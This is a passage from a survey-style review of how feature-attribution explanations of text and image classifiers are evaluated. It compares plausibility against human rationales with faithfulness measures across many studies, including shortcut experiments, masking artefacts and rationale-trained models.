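Atanasova and colleagues also computed explanations for untrained models with random weights. On film reviews, plain gradients had a MAP of 0.106 for the untrained LSTM and 0.108 for the trained one, compared with 0.079 for random scores. The trained LSTM was a weak classifier, with an F1 of 0.57, but both models' explanations matched human rationales better than chance and almost equally well.

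### Explanations of grammatical choices

*Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (Ding and Koehn, 2021) tests saliency explanations of models that predict the next word in a text. No one had marked the evidence for such predictions, so the paper takes its references from grammar. After "the consultant that loves the parents", the next verb should be singular to agree with "consultant". If the model chooses a singular verb, an explanation passes if "consultant" scores higher than "parents". If the model wrongly chooses a plural verb, the explanation passes only if "parents" scores higher. Unlike a human rationale for the correct label, this reference therefore allows for the model's mistakes.

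Their main faithfulness test was consistency. They swapped nouns without changing the grammar, such as changing "The nun bought the son a gift" to "The woman bought the boy a gift". The model should choose the next word the same way in both versions, so they measured the correlation between the two sets of word scores.

They compared plain gradients, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over copies of the text with random noise added to the word representations. The models were an LSTM, a QRNN (a faster relative of the LSTM) and a transformer, the type of network behind BERT and current language models. Each cell gives the pass rate on the grammar test, then the consistency score. The results are for artificial sentences in which the model chose the correct verb form.

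| Method | LSTM | QRNN | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.371 / 0.532 | 0.536 / 0.226 | 0.785 / 0.367 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.951 / 0.481 | 0.692 / 0.166 | 0.879 / 0.604 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.941 / 0.736 | 0.764 / 0.448 | 0.786 / 0.521 |
| ρ | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

For the transformer, both tests rank the three methods in the same order. For the LSTM, SmoothGrad passed the grammar test most often but was the least consistent. Whether the tests agree can therefore depend on the model being explained, even when the methods and sentences are the same.

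In a second faithfulness test, Ding and Koehn compared each model's explanations with those of a smaller model trained to imitate it. SmoothGrad again did best for the transformer on all four datasets, but usually did badly for the other two networks. The transformer results matter most today because current language models are transformers, though Ding and Koehn warn against applying results from one model configuration to another.

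### Consistency across languages

Zaman and Belinkov, in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, objected to tests that delete words. A model never sees such broken sentences in training, so its output may change because the text is strange, not because the deleted words were important. They used translations instead. If a multilingual model is given the same sentence pair in English and German, a faithful method should give high scores to matching words.

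Their procedure first computes word scores in both languages. A program then aligns the words and adds up the scores of all the German words that match one English word, so "20" and "Uhr" together are compared with "8pm". The faithfulness score is the rank correlation between the English scores and the aligned scores, averaged over Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French. They also computed comprehensiveness and sufficiency on the English texts. These are the results for some of the 13 versions they tested, with the L2 norm where a method needs one:

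| Method | MAP | Cross-lingual consistency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.653 | 0.566 | 0.316 |
| Gradient × input | 0.651 | 0.720 | 0.315 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.633 | 0.610 | 0.310 |
| Occlusion | 0.547 | 0.148 | 0.290 |
| Shapley values | 0.522 | 0.228 | 0.291 |
| Layer activation | 0.437 | 0.697 | 0.311 |
| LIME | 0.407 | 0.042 | 0.297 |

Zaman and Belinkov conclude that different methods are best for plausibility and faithfulness. The top-scoring methods do differ, but plain gradients beat gradient times input on plausibility by only 0.002. Across all 13 versions, MAP has a rank correlation of 0.57 with cross-lingual consistency, 0.72 with comprehensiveness and 0.42 with sufficiency, so the plausibility ranking agrees moderately with the ranking on each faithfulness measure.

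The comparison is indirect because the plausibility scores are for BERT on e-SNLI, while the faithfulness scores are for two multilingual models on XNLI, a translated dataset for the same task. The comprehensiveness scores are also so close together that small errors could change their order. Their standard deviation across versions was 0.01, compared with 0.25 for cross-lingual consistency.

Layer activation shows a weakness of the consistency test. This method scores each word by how strongly it activates one layer of the network, so its scores are the same whatever label the researcher wants to explain. It can't explain why the model chose "contradiction" over "neutral", but it came second on cross-lingual consistency. A method that always ranked nouns above other words would probably do well too, for the same reason.

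### When faithfulness measures disagree

Wang and colleagues scored integrated gradients, attention and LIME on English sentiment texts and on pairs of questions that may or may not mean the same thing. For plausibility, they compared each explanation with the annotators' sets of sufficient evidence and kept the highest token F1. They measured faithfulness with comprehensiveness and their own consistency score.

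For the consistency score, annotators made small changes to each text, such as replacing "fresh dialogue, energetic music" with "novel dialogue, vigorous music". The score is high if a method ranks the words in a similar order before and after the change. For RoBERTa-base, the results on the sentiment texts were:

| Method | Token F1 | Comprehensiveness | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 41.5 | 0.568 | 61.0 |
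| Integrated gradients | 37.4 | 0.392 | 64.1 |
| Attention | 33.2 | 0.128 | 69.2 |

If faithfulness means comprehensiveness, the most plausible method is also the most faithful. If it means consistency, the order is exactly reversed. The table below gives the rank correlations with token F1 for all three of their models on both tasks:

| Task and model | ρ with comprehensiveness | ρ with consistency |
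|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, LSTM | 0 | 0 |
| Sentiment, RoBERTa-base | 1 | −1 |
| Sentiment, RoBERTa-large | 1 | −0.5 |
| Question pairs, LSTM | −0.5 | −1 |
| Question pairs, RoBERTa-base | −0.5 | 1 |
| Question pairs, RoBERTa-large | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Neither measure gives stable results. The zeros for the LSTM on sentiment are weak evidence, because the three methods had almost the same token F1 (36.6 to 36.9). Attention was the most consistent method in all six comparisons but had the lowest comprehensiveness in five of them, so a study that includes attention will often reach different conclusions with the two tests.

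*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that choosing one of these criteria is not a neutral decision about measurement. Even within a single criterion, a program that removes words or pixels has to replace them with something, such as a blank, an average value or noise. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that rankings of attribution methods are highly sensitive to the choice of replacement. A study could therefore find that plausibility and faithfulness conflict when it uses one replacement and agree when it uses another, even with the same explanations.

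### The case that the two go together

Lu and Ma (2024), in *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?*, argue most directly that researchers don't have to choose between faithfulness and plausibility. They explained BERT and RoBERTa classifiers with six methods on three tasks: sentiment in SST-2, the purpose of requests to a voice assistant (SNIPS), and the topic of newsgroup posts. They measured faithfulness with comprehensiveness, sufficiency and the change in log-odds after replacing the top words with padding.

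Shapley values and LIME generally did best. For BERT on the newsgroup posts, Shapley values had a comprehensiveness of 0.887 and LIME 0.688, compared with 0.435 for attention weights, 0.268 for gradient times input and 0.216 for integrated gradients. Shapley values and LIME also shared the most top words with the reference explanations.

Lu and Ma took their reference from GPT-4, however, rather than from people. They wanted something closer to expert judgement than the crowdworkers' rationales used in two 2022 studies, by El Zini and colleagues on sentiment analysis and by Sato and colleagues on automated short-answer scoring. GPT-4 ranked the words by their contribution to the label. Lu and Ma checked its rankings against one researcher's on 74 to 86 texts from each set of sentiment texts and voice requests, and found rank correlations between 0.71 and 0.86. That is good agreement, but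 with a single person and on very short texts. They didn't report a check for the newsgroup posts.

The attribution methods' full rankings correlated only weakly with GPT-4's. This is less serious than it sounds, because neutral words have no sensible order. For the film-review phrase "something the true film buff will enjoy", GPT-4 ranked "enjoy" first and "buff", "will" and "the" last, but few people would defend the order of those last three.

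Lu and Ma therefore rely on the top four words, where Shapley values and LIME overlapped with GPT-4 by more than 60% on the sentiment texts and voice requests. This is not far above chance. The sentiment texts they used with BERT averaged 7.4 words, so four words picked at random would include about 54% of GPT-4's four. For RoBERTa's sentiment texts, which averaged 8.9 words, the figure is 45%. The evidence for high plausibility is therefore weaker than it appears from the percentages, although the ranking of the methods could still be right.

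The faithfulness results are stronger, but they favour methods that alter the text. Shapley values and LIME both measure how the output changes when words are missing, which is close to what the faithfulness tests measure. The words GPT-4 chose also did well, scoring 0.585 for comprehensiveness on the newsgroup posts, higher than any gradient or attention method, even though GPT-4 had no access to BERT. The human rationales in the tests by Fayyaz and colleagues had a similar advantage.

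Atanasova and colleagues also found that plausibility and faithfulness mostly go together, but in their study the gradient methods scored best, ahead of LIME and Shapley values. The two results therefore can't both be used to choose a method. One possible reason for the conflict is how each team combined the gradient's many numbers into a score for each word, since that choice alone moved gradient times input from the top of one ranking to near the bottom.

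### Newer language models and medical texts

*ICE* (2026) compares the plausibility and faithfulness of explanations for GPT-2, DeepSeek and Mistral on e-SNLI. It measures plausibility by IOU with human rationales and faithfulness by a win rate, where less than 50% means an explanation is worse than uninformative. The two measures were practically uncorrelated for every model, with correlations below 0.04 in absolute value.

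*ICE* uses only two methods, attention and gradients, which is too few to rank, so its correlation is most likely between scores for individual explanations, not between rankings of methods. A method could rank first for both plausibility and faithfulness even if its most plausible explanations were no more faithful than its others. For someone reading a single explanation, though, the correlation between individual explanations is more relevant, and in *ICE* a plausible explanation was no more likely to be faithful.

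*ICE* also reports win rates below 50% in 18 of 56 English tests that deleted words, mostly with gradients. In these cases, the gradients gave the highest scores to function words at the start of the sentence and ignored the words relevant to the task. Few people would mark those function words as evidence, so these explanations seem to fail on both plausibility and faithfulness.

The same was true of one weak method in a medical test. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) explains a small model's decisions about how urgently patients need care. The case descriptions contain sentences with real clinical signs, and some also include misleading details. LIME and two versions of SHAP scored better on comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a deletion test than a method that deletes one word at a time.

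The other three methods also chose more sensible words than the one-word method. In a stroke case, deleting any single word changed the model's confidence by less than 0.01, and the one-word method ranked filler words and misleading details too high. The other three ranked the main signs of a stroke first. This is evidence that plausibility and faithfulness can both be used to detect a method that doesn't work, but it doesn't show that they would rank the three better methods in the same order.

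### Comparing models instead of methods

Some claims that plausibility and faithfulness are separate come from comparing models. Atanasova and colleagues call them separate properties because models with high faithfulness scores did not always score well on agreement with human rationales. On e-SNLI, BERT was more plausible, with a best MAP of 0.624 against 0.600 for the convolutional network, but the convolutional network was more faithful, with a best masking score of 31.6 against 37.1 (lower is better). The difference in faithfulness may partly reflect accuracy. The convolutional network made more mistakes before any words were masked, so its performance curve started lower and had less area under it.

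*DuTrust* (2021), a benchmark of Chinese sentiment texts, shows a similar split between faithfulness and plausibility. Simpler models had more consistent explanations, a measure of faithfulness. An LSTM scored highest with every attribution method, and the base version of ERNIE, a Chinese language model, scored higher than the large version. But the plausibility of LIME's explanations rose with the model's accuracy.

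Image researchers have found something similar with robust models, which keep working when images are noisy or deliberately altered. Earlier studies had shown that heat maps for these models look more convincing to people. *EvalAttAI* (Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the maps were also more faithful, using small photographs and medical images of colon tissue, skin and blood cells. It compared an ordinary network, a network trained on noisy images, and a Bayesian network, which represents its weights as probability distributions.

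Two common tests, deleting the most important pixels and inserting them into a blank image, gave contradictory results. Nielsen and colleagues therefore added a faint copy of the heat map to the image and measured how far accuracy fell. By this test, the Bayesian network's explanations were consistently more faithful when they used plain gradients, but the explanations of robust models in general were not. Nielsen and colleagues didn't score plausibility, so we can't tell from their study how large the gap between plausibility and faithfulness is. Their test favours plain gradients, because for a very small change of a given size, moving along the gradient changes the output the most.

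### The rankings side by side

The table covers the studies that scored attribution methods on both criteria.

| Study | Methods | Faithfulness measure | Do the rankings agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeYoung and colleagues | Attention, gradients, LIME | Comprehensiveness | Reversed on three datasets, identical on one, mixed on three |
| DeYoung and colleagues | Attention, gradients, LIME | Sufficiency | Identical on two datasets, mixed on five |
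| Atanasova and colleagues | Five methods | Performance as top words are masked | Mostly yes in eight of nine comparisons, no in one |
| Ding and Koehn | Three gradient methods | Consistency after swapping nouns | Yes for the transformer, partly for the QRNN, no for the LSTM |
| Zaman and Belinkov | 13 versions of eight methods | Cross-lingual consistency, comprehensiveness, sufficiency | Moderately (ρ of 0.57, 0.72 and 0.42) |
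| Wang and colleagues | Integrated gradients, attention, LIME | Comprehensiveness, consistency | Comprehensiveness: identical in two of six comparisons, mixed in four. Consistency: identical in one, reversed in two, mixed in three |
| Lu and Ma | Six methods | Log-odds, comprehensiveness, sufficiency | The same two methods lead, with GPT-4 as the reference |
| *ICE* | Attention, gradients | Win rate | No correlation, probably between individual explanations |
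| *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* | LIME, two versions of SHAP, deleting one word | Comprehensiveness, sufficiency, deletion | The same method is worst on both |

The highest correlations tend to come from studies that compare more methods, partly because some of those methods do badly on everything. It is easier to tell a broken method from a working one than to choose between two that work. In Zaman and Belinkov's results, the five most plausible versions had MAP scores between 0.633 and 0.653, well ahead of the rest, and all five were among the better ones on cross-lingual consistency. But of those five, the three that tied for most plausible were the least consistent.

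## Why do the two kinds of score come apart?

An explanation that agrees with people but scores badly for faithfulness may be wrong about the model. The scores may also differ because the model relies on words that people would never mark, the human rationale leaves out something the model needs, or the faithfulness test is faulty. Some methods may pick out sensible words regardless of what the model does, and training on human rationales can have the same effect.

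### Cues that people ignore

If a model relies on a strange cue, an accurate explanation has to mark that cue, so it will not match human rationales. This is hard to confirm on ordinary data, because nobody knows which words the model used. Some researchers therefore plant a cue and check whether attribution methods find it.

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues added invented tokens to film reviews and Wikipedia comments. In the simplest version, the token "#0" or "#1" determines the label. In the second, it does so only if another special token is present. In the third, the label depends on whether "#0" or "#1" comes first. They trained BERT and LSTM classifiers on a mixture of altered and ordinary texts.

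To check that the classifiers had learned the cue, they used test texts whose labels depended on nothing else. Accuracy was at least 99.7%, compared with 50% for classifiers trained only on the original texts. The researchers then counted how many of each method's top tokens were planted ones, looking at the top token for the simplest cue and the top two for the others. These are averages over three datasets and three kinds of cue:

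| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients, L2 norm | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Integrated gradients, masked-text baseline | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Gradient × input | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Plain gradients, average | 0.42 | 0.35 |

When a model relies on a cue that people wouldn't mark as a reason for the label, the most faithful method can easily be the least plausible. For example, nobody would mark the planted cue "#0" to justify a film review's label. On BERT, plain gradients with the L2 norm find this cue almost every time, so they would score close to zero against human rationales. A method that misses the cue has more room in its top tokens for words people would mark.

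Bastings and colleagues took these results from a single training run of each model, so small differences may not mean much. The large differences show how much the results depend on the settings. Their version of gradient times input adds up the products for each token, which ranks tokens in the same order as averaging the products would. Atanasova and colleagues had also found that averaging worked badly for BERT.

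Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, made a cue from the articles already in the text. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in the positive reviews and to "a" in the negative ones. An LSTM with attention reached over 97% accuracy, which it could do only by using the articles. But articles received 8.6% of the attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words. One likely reason is that the LSTM mixes each word with its neighbours before attention is applied.

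They also tested hard-selection models, which classify a text from selected words alone. These models selected almost only articles. But when half of each review contained articles unrelated to the label, one of the two designs often selected those and missed some of the useful ones. Restricting a classifier to the selected words doesn't guarantee that it uses all of them.

Planted cues can also mislead researchers, because a model may learn only some of them. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images with informative objects in the centre and at the edges. The network reached 100% accuracy but ignored the objects in the centre. A researcher who assumed that it used both sets of objects would have marked down an accurate explanation. Zhang and colleagues therefore built networks with weights set by hand, so that they knew which pixels affected the output.

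These experiments show that strange cues can separate plausibility from faithfulness, but not how often this happens in ordinary classifiers. The newsgroup classifier that relied on "Posting" is one real case. But not every shortcut has this effect. Bastings and colleagues cite work on sentiment classifiers that largely ignored the rest of a review if it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10". Most people would also accept that rating as evidence, so an explanation that marked it would be both faithful and plausible.

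### Human rationales that don't suit the model

Carton and colleagues scored human rationales for faithfulness as if they were a model's explanations, using six datasets and four kinds of model, from logistic regression to RoBERTa. RoBERTa was the most accurate model, but on five of the six datasets human rationales had lower sufficiency for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or random forests. Their comprehensiveness for RoBERTa was only about 0.3 to 0.5. An explanation identical to the human rationale would therefore agree perfectly with people but get the same middling faithfulness scores.

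The table shows four examples of what can go wrong, three of them from the first section. Higher is better for both scores here.

| Text | What people marked | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A passage about the album *No Way Out* and a claim about its release year | Evidence without the album's title | 0.005 | 0.224 | The rationale lacks information the model needs |
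| A comment with two personal attacks | One attack | 1.0 | 0.001 | The other attack is enough for the label |
| A man sits in one sentence and lies down in the other | The two verbs | 0.002 | 0.999 | The model hasn't learned that the verbs conflict |
| A harmless comment | Nothing | 0.971 | 0.0 | The model predicts "no attack" even for empty text |

Carton and colleagues class the first two examples as failures of the human rationale and the last two as failures of the measures. But the low sufficiency score in the third example is accurate, because the model couldn't get the answer from the two verbs alone.

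Their correction deals with the fourth problem. It starts from the null difference, which is how far the probability of the predicted label falls when the whole text is removed:

null difference = max(0, p(x) − p(empty text))

normalised sufficiency = (sufficiency − sufficiency of an empty rationale) / null difference

normalised comprehensiveness = comprehensiveness / null difference

Both results are limited to between 0 and 1. For the harmless comment, the human rationale is empty, so the numerator of the first fraction is 0.971 − 0.971. Normalised sufficiency is therefore 0, whereas sufficiency before normalisation was near-perfect.

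The correction can also raise a score. Suppose a model gives the label "supports" a probability of 0.90 for a claim and its source, 0.72 without the marked words, and 0.70 with no text. Comprehensiveness is 0.18, but removing all the text lowers the probability by only 0.20, so normalised comprehensiveness is 0.18/0.20, or 0.90. On FEVER, human rationales seemed more comprehensive for refuted claims than for supported ones before the correction, which largely removed the difference.

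Normalised scores become unstable when the null difference is small. If it is 0.02, a change of 0.01 in one probability moves the score by half its range. If it is 0, the model is at least as confident with no text as with the full text, and both fractions are undefined.

A rationale can also score low on sufficiency because the model wasn't trained on such short inputs. Carton and colleagues tested this by training RoBERTa on the human rationales alone. On e-SNLI, the accuracy of a model trained on full texts dropped sharply when it received only the marked words, but training on the marked words raised accuracy significantly. This suggests that the rationales contained enough information and that the original model couldn't use it in that form.

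However, the e-SNLI marks may reveal the label. For neutral pairs, annotators could mark words only in the hypothesis, and they marked about 16% of the words in those pairs, compared with nearly 40% for entailment. A model trained on the marked words could learn to predict the label from how many there are and which sentence they come from. Retraining also produces a new model, so its accuracy can't show what the original model used.

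Human rationales did well in the masking tests by Fayyaz and colleagues, so they aren't always a poor fit. Researchers therefore have to measure the mismatch for each model and task.

### Faults in the faithfulness test

Most faithfulness tests delete or mask words, which produces texts unlike those in training. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) argues that the model's output on such texts depends partly on its random starting weights and its default predictions, neither of which is related to the deleted words. In the experiments by Carton and colleagues, RoBERTa's accuracy settled after one pass through the training data, but the sufficiency and comprehensiveness of the same human rationales kept changing.

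Zhang and colleagues measured how badly unfamiliar inputs can distort a test. One of their hand-built networks counts pixels to find the most common colour in a picture. In one version, any colour the network wasn't built to recognise disturbs the count, much as unfamiliar inputs can disturb a trained network. In the other, such colours have no effect.

They ranked attribution methods with three tests and compared each ranking with the true one. Insertion adds the highest-scoring pixels first, and deletion removes them first. Sensitivity-N removes random groups of pixels and checks whether the output changes in line with their scores. The table gives the rank correlations with the truth:

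| Test | Unfamiliar colours disturb the output | Unfamiliar colours have no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Deletion | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.65 | 0.81 |

All three tests did worse when unfamiliar colours disturbed the output. None was perfect even without that problem, so unfamiliar inputs can't be the only source of error. The networks are artificial and process only images, so these figures don't apply directly to comprehensiveness scores for text. But the networks provide a known right answer to check the tests against, which ordinary classifiers don't.

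Unfamiliar inputs also make the tests easy to game. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows ways to optimise scores such as sufficiency when the masked texts are unlike the training data. *F-Fidelity* (2024) describes one remedy, which is to remove only a limited, randomly sampled part of the input. *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (2022) found that comprehensiveness and sufficiency can mislead when the texts come from a different domain than the training data, and recommends comparing each method with random scores.

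Redundant evidence causes a different error, which would remain even if the model handled shortened texts perfectly. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a function that outputs "yes" if either of two features is present. If both are present, removing one doesn't change the output, so the test treats that feature as useless.

The same can happen with the film review from the first section. Suppose the classifier gives "negative" these probabilities:

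| Words left in the review | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|
| Full text | 0.95 |
| Without "extraordinarily horrendous" | 0.93 |
| Without "waste any more words on it" | 0.92 |
| Without either phrase | 0.10 |

An explanation that marks only "extraordinarily horrendous" has a comprehensiveness of 0.02, although that phrase raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.92 when the other is missing. If we treat each phrase as a single unit, the Shapley value for "extraordinarily horrendous" is the average of its effects without and with the other phrase, 0.82 and 0.02, or 0.42. An explanation based on Shapley values could therefore be right about this phrase and still score low on comprehensiveness.

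Carton and colleagues looked for redundancy by dropping random words from human rationales. If sufficiency falls slowly while comprehensiveness falls quickly, the rationale probably contains several pieces of evidence that are each enough on their own. They found this pattern in film reviews, short review excerpts and comments with personal attacks. In e-SNLI and MultiRC, sufficiency fell quickly and comprehensiveness mostly fell slowly, which suggests that the marked words work only in combination. In FEVER, both fell quickly. In the text, they interpret this as a sign of irrelevant words, but according to the paper's own key, it means that the rationales are concise.

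Masking also relies on each piece of evidence having its own place in the input. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) points out that this assumption fails for written explanations of image classifiers. The explanations "cat body" and "striped pattern" refer to much the same pixels, so masking those pixels can't show which one describes what the classifier used.

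### Methods that favour sensible words

A method that usually marks striking adjectives and nouns will agree with people whatever the model does. The clearest demonstration is a version of *UNIREX* (Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2022) in which one language model classifies the text and a separate one, the extractor, is trained only to predict which words people marked. The extractor gets no information about how the classifier reached its answer. The table compares the extractor's explanations with those from integrated gradients, which do depend on the classifier.

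| Dataset | Extractor, AUPRC | Extractor, comprehensiveness | Integrated gradients, AUPRC | Integrated gradients, comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.844 | 0.142 | 0.499 | 0.119 |
| Movie Reviews | 0.943 | 0.024 | 0.089 | 0.134 |
| CoS-E | 0.761 | 0.180 | 0.401 | 0.216 |
| MultiRC | 0.718 | 0.127 | 0.187 | 0.162 |
| e-SNLI | 0.879 | 0.311 | 0.478 | 0.308 |

On Movie Reviews, the extractor agreed almost perfectly with people, but removing the words it chose hardly affected the classifier. Redundancy could explain some of this, because long reviews contain plenty of other evidence. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because the extractor's sufficiency was also poor, at 0.238 compared with 0.107 for plain gradients (lower is better).

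On e-SNLI, the extractor's explanations scored as well on comprehensiveness as those from integrated gradients. They couldn't have been based on the classifier's reasoning, so the classifier probably relied on many of the words people mark. A good faithfulness score therefore doesn't show that an explanation was derived from the model it's meant to explain.

There is less evidence that ordinary attribution methods behave this way. Atanasova and colleagues found that gradients matched human rationales about equally well for a trained and an untrained LSTM, which suggests they might. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, report that some methods are more likely than others to highlight unimportant parts of an image. But Zhou and colleagues object that a trained network may not use the features this kind of benchmark assumes it does. Their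 own beer-review test doesn't show a preference for sensible words either, since attention gave articles a roughly proportionate share.

### Training on human rationales

Researchers can also train the classifier itself on human rationales. In *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024) trained classifiers to favour the correct label more when given only the words people marked than when given random words from the same text. They argue that this changes the model's reasoning instead of adjusting the explanation method to produce explanations people like.

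They report results for nine combinations of dataset and model, with LIME as the explanation method. Agreement with people rose in all nine, by 0.4 to 7 points of AUPRC. Sufficiency improved in seven and stayed the same in two, while comprehensiveness fell in six, by at most 0.10. Plausibility therefore rose without a consistent rise or a clear fall in faithfulness. Part of the improvement in sufficiency may have occurred because these classifiers were trained on short extracts, which the sufficiency test also uses as input.

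Both scores can rise together if researchers train for both. When Chan and colleagues also trained for faithfulness on Movie Reviews, comprehensiveness rose from 0.024 to 0.283, though it varied widely between runs, and AUPRC barely changed. *Refer* (2023) describes a system that trains the extractor and classifier together. On e-SNLI, token F1 rose from 0.254 to 0.792, comprehensiveness rose from 0.243 to 0.329, and sufficiency improved from 0.205 to 0.059. On CoS-E, there was still a slight trade-off between plausibility and faithfulness.

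These improvements are less impressive than they look because the training directly optimised comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The system's mistakes are more informative. When *Refer*'s classifier was wrong, token F1 was still 0.70, but sufficiency was 0.157, compared with 0.049 when it was right. The explanations still matched the human rationales fairly well, but the marked words supported the prediction less well.

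*ER-TEST* (Joshi, Chan and colleagues, 2022) provides better evidence that such training can change how a model works. It tested models trained on e-SNLI with a penalty for disagreeing with human rationales. The best version of the penalty raised accuracy from 76% to 79% on e-SNLI and from 46% to 55% on a different inference dataset. A change in the explanations alone could not have raised accuracy.

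### How to tell the causes apart

Several of these causes can operate at once, so one pair of scores isn't enough to tell which are responsible. The table lists an experiment for each possible cause.

| Possible cause | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The model uses a strange cue | Change the suspected cue and leave the human-marked words alone | The output changes |
| The human rationale is incomplete | Ask people to mark all the evidence, then repeat the test | The human rationale's faithfulness scores rise |
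| Masked texts are too unnatural | Train the model on partly masked texts as well, then repeat the test | The gap shrinks |
| The evidence is redundant | Remove the marked words and the other evidence, separately and together | The output changes only when both are gone |
| The method favours sensible words | Explain a model with random weights | The explanation hardly changes |
| Training taught the system to imitate people | Plant a shortcut and train with and without human rationales | Both models use the shortcut, but only the explanations trained on rationales leave it out |

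Most of these experiments have complications. For example, a model trained on masked texts differs somewhat from the original, and its explanations may change along with the test results. Changing a suspected cue is simpler, but it can only test cues that someone already suspects.

The two scores can also differ when nothing is wrong with the explanations. Suppose that agreement with people ranked the attribution methods in *AttributionLab* in exactly the true order of faithfulness. When unfamiliar colours disturbed the output, that ranking would still have a correlation of only 0.47 with the ranking from the deletion test, and 0.02 with the one from the insertion test. A researcher who had only the insertion scores would wrongly conclude that plausibility and faithfulness were unrelated.

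Stronger evidence against an explanation is that it leaves out something the model demonstrably used. If changing "the" to "a" throughout a beer review reverses the model's label, an explanation that marks only "one of the best", because it is praise, leaves out that cue, however high its scores are.

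## What can a plausibility score be used for?

An accurate explanation of the beer-review classifier would mark the articles "the" and "a", but ranking explanations by agreement with human rationales would put it last. Because of cases like this, some researchers argue that nobody should choose an explanation method by its plausibility. Others keep plausibility as one criterion among several, because an explanation has to make sense to the people who read it.

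### The case against ranking methods by plausibility

Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, show how such a ranking can go wrong, using a linear classifier that recognises handwritten digits. Its score for each digit is a sum of pixel values multiplied by weights, so those products explain the score exactly. They measured agreement with people by the Pointing Game, which checks whether the pixel that an explanation scores highest lies inside a box around the digit.

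They then changed the weights for the top-left pixel so that it added the same large amount to every digit's score. This didn't change which digit scored highest, so accuracy stayed at 79.51%. But the corner pixel now had the highest value in every explanation, and the Pointing Game score fell from 100% to 0%. The explanations were exact both times, so a researcher who relied on the Pointing Game would have blamed the method for a property of the model. This holds even though the corner pixel doesn't explain why the model chose a 7 over a 1, since it favours neither.

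Jin, Li and Hamarneh make a broader argument in *Rethinking AI Explainability and Plausibility* (2023) and a later version of the paper. They compare an explanation method to a telescope, which should show what is there and not what the observer expected. A plausibility score depends on both the model and the method. If researchers keep the method and train the model on human rationales, a higher score may mean that the model has learned better features. If they keep the model and switch methods, the model's reasoning hasn't changed, so a higher score may only mean that the new method hides the odd parts of that reasoning.

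Their other objection is about trust. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and a person working alone is right 70% of the time, regardless of whether the model is right. If plausible explanations lead the person to accept 90% of the model's answers, right or wrong, and use their own answer otherwise, the person will be correct in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 79% of cases, which is worse than the model alone. Jin and colleagues prove that if plausibility is unrelated to whether the model is right, the person and model together can never be more accurate than the better of the two alone.

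If the person instead accepts 90% of the right answers but only 50% of the wrong ones, they accept a right answer in 72% of cases and reject the model's answer in 18%. They get 70% of those rejected cases right, so their accuracy is 0.72 + 0.18 × 0.7, or about 85%. Jin and colleagues therefore want explanations to be more plausible when the model is right than when it is wrong.

They also reanalysed a study in which 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours from scans with the help of a model's grade and a heat map. The surgeons rated how closely each map matched their clinical judgement, from 0 to 10. The average was 6.45 for the 649 decisions that agreed with the model and 3.82 for the 95 that didn't. This fits the idea that plausible maps persuade people, but surgeons who already agreed with the model's grade may simply have liked its map better.

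In a separate test of 16 explanation methods on brain scans, the methods with higher average plausibility also produced more misleading explanations, meaning plausible explanations of wrong predictions. Part of this result follows from the definition, because a method that raises plausibility on every scan will also raise it on the scans the model gets wrong. The methods differed in faithfulness too, and Jin and colleagues say they don't know whether the pattern would hold among faithful methods alone.

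### The case for keeping it

*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation criteria, keeps plausibility on its list as an aid to accepting and interpreting explanations. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) says that similarity to human rationales can be desirable for some uses, even if the explanation doesn't perfectly match the model's reasoning. For example, a doctor may want software to find the passages in a medical article that support a conclusion. Agreement with human rationales is a sensible measure of performance on this search task, but the passages don't have to explain the software's own reasoning.

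Jin and colleagues accept that plausible explanations are easier to understand. Neurosurgeons preferred heat maps that missed relevant regions to maps that included irrelevant ones, because they struggled to interpret the irrelevant regions. But an explanation can also be clear without being plausible. If a classifier recognises bees by the flowers they sit on, a heat map over the petals may be puzzling. Adding the caption "flower" makes the reasoning obvious, although people would not accept a flower as a good reason to identify a bee.

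Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, give a different reason to think about readers. They reject plausibility as a goal because people want to understand a model's decision, not to be persuaded that it is right. But they argue that faithfulness alone isn't enough. When people see highlighted words, they assume that the model used them in a particular way, perhaps as a summary of the text or as evidence for a decision. If the model used them differently, the highlights will mislead readers.

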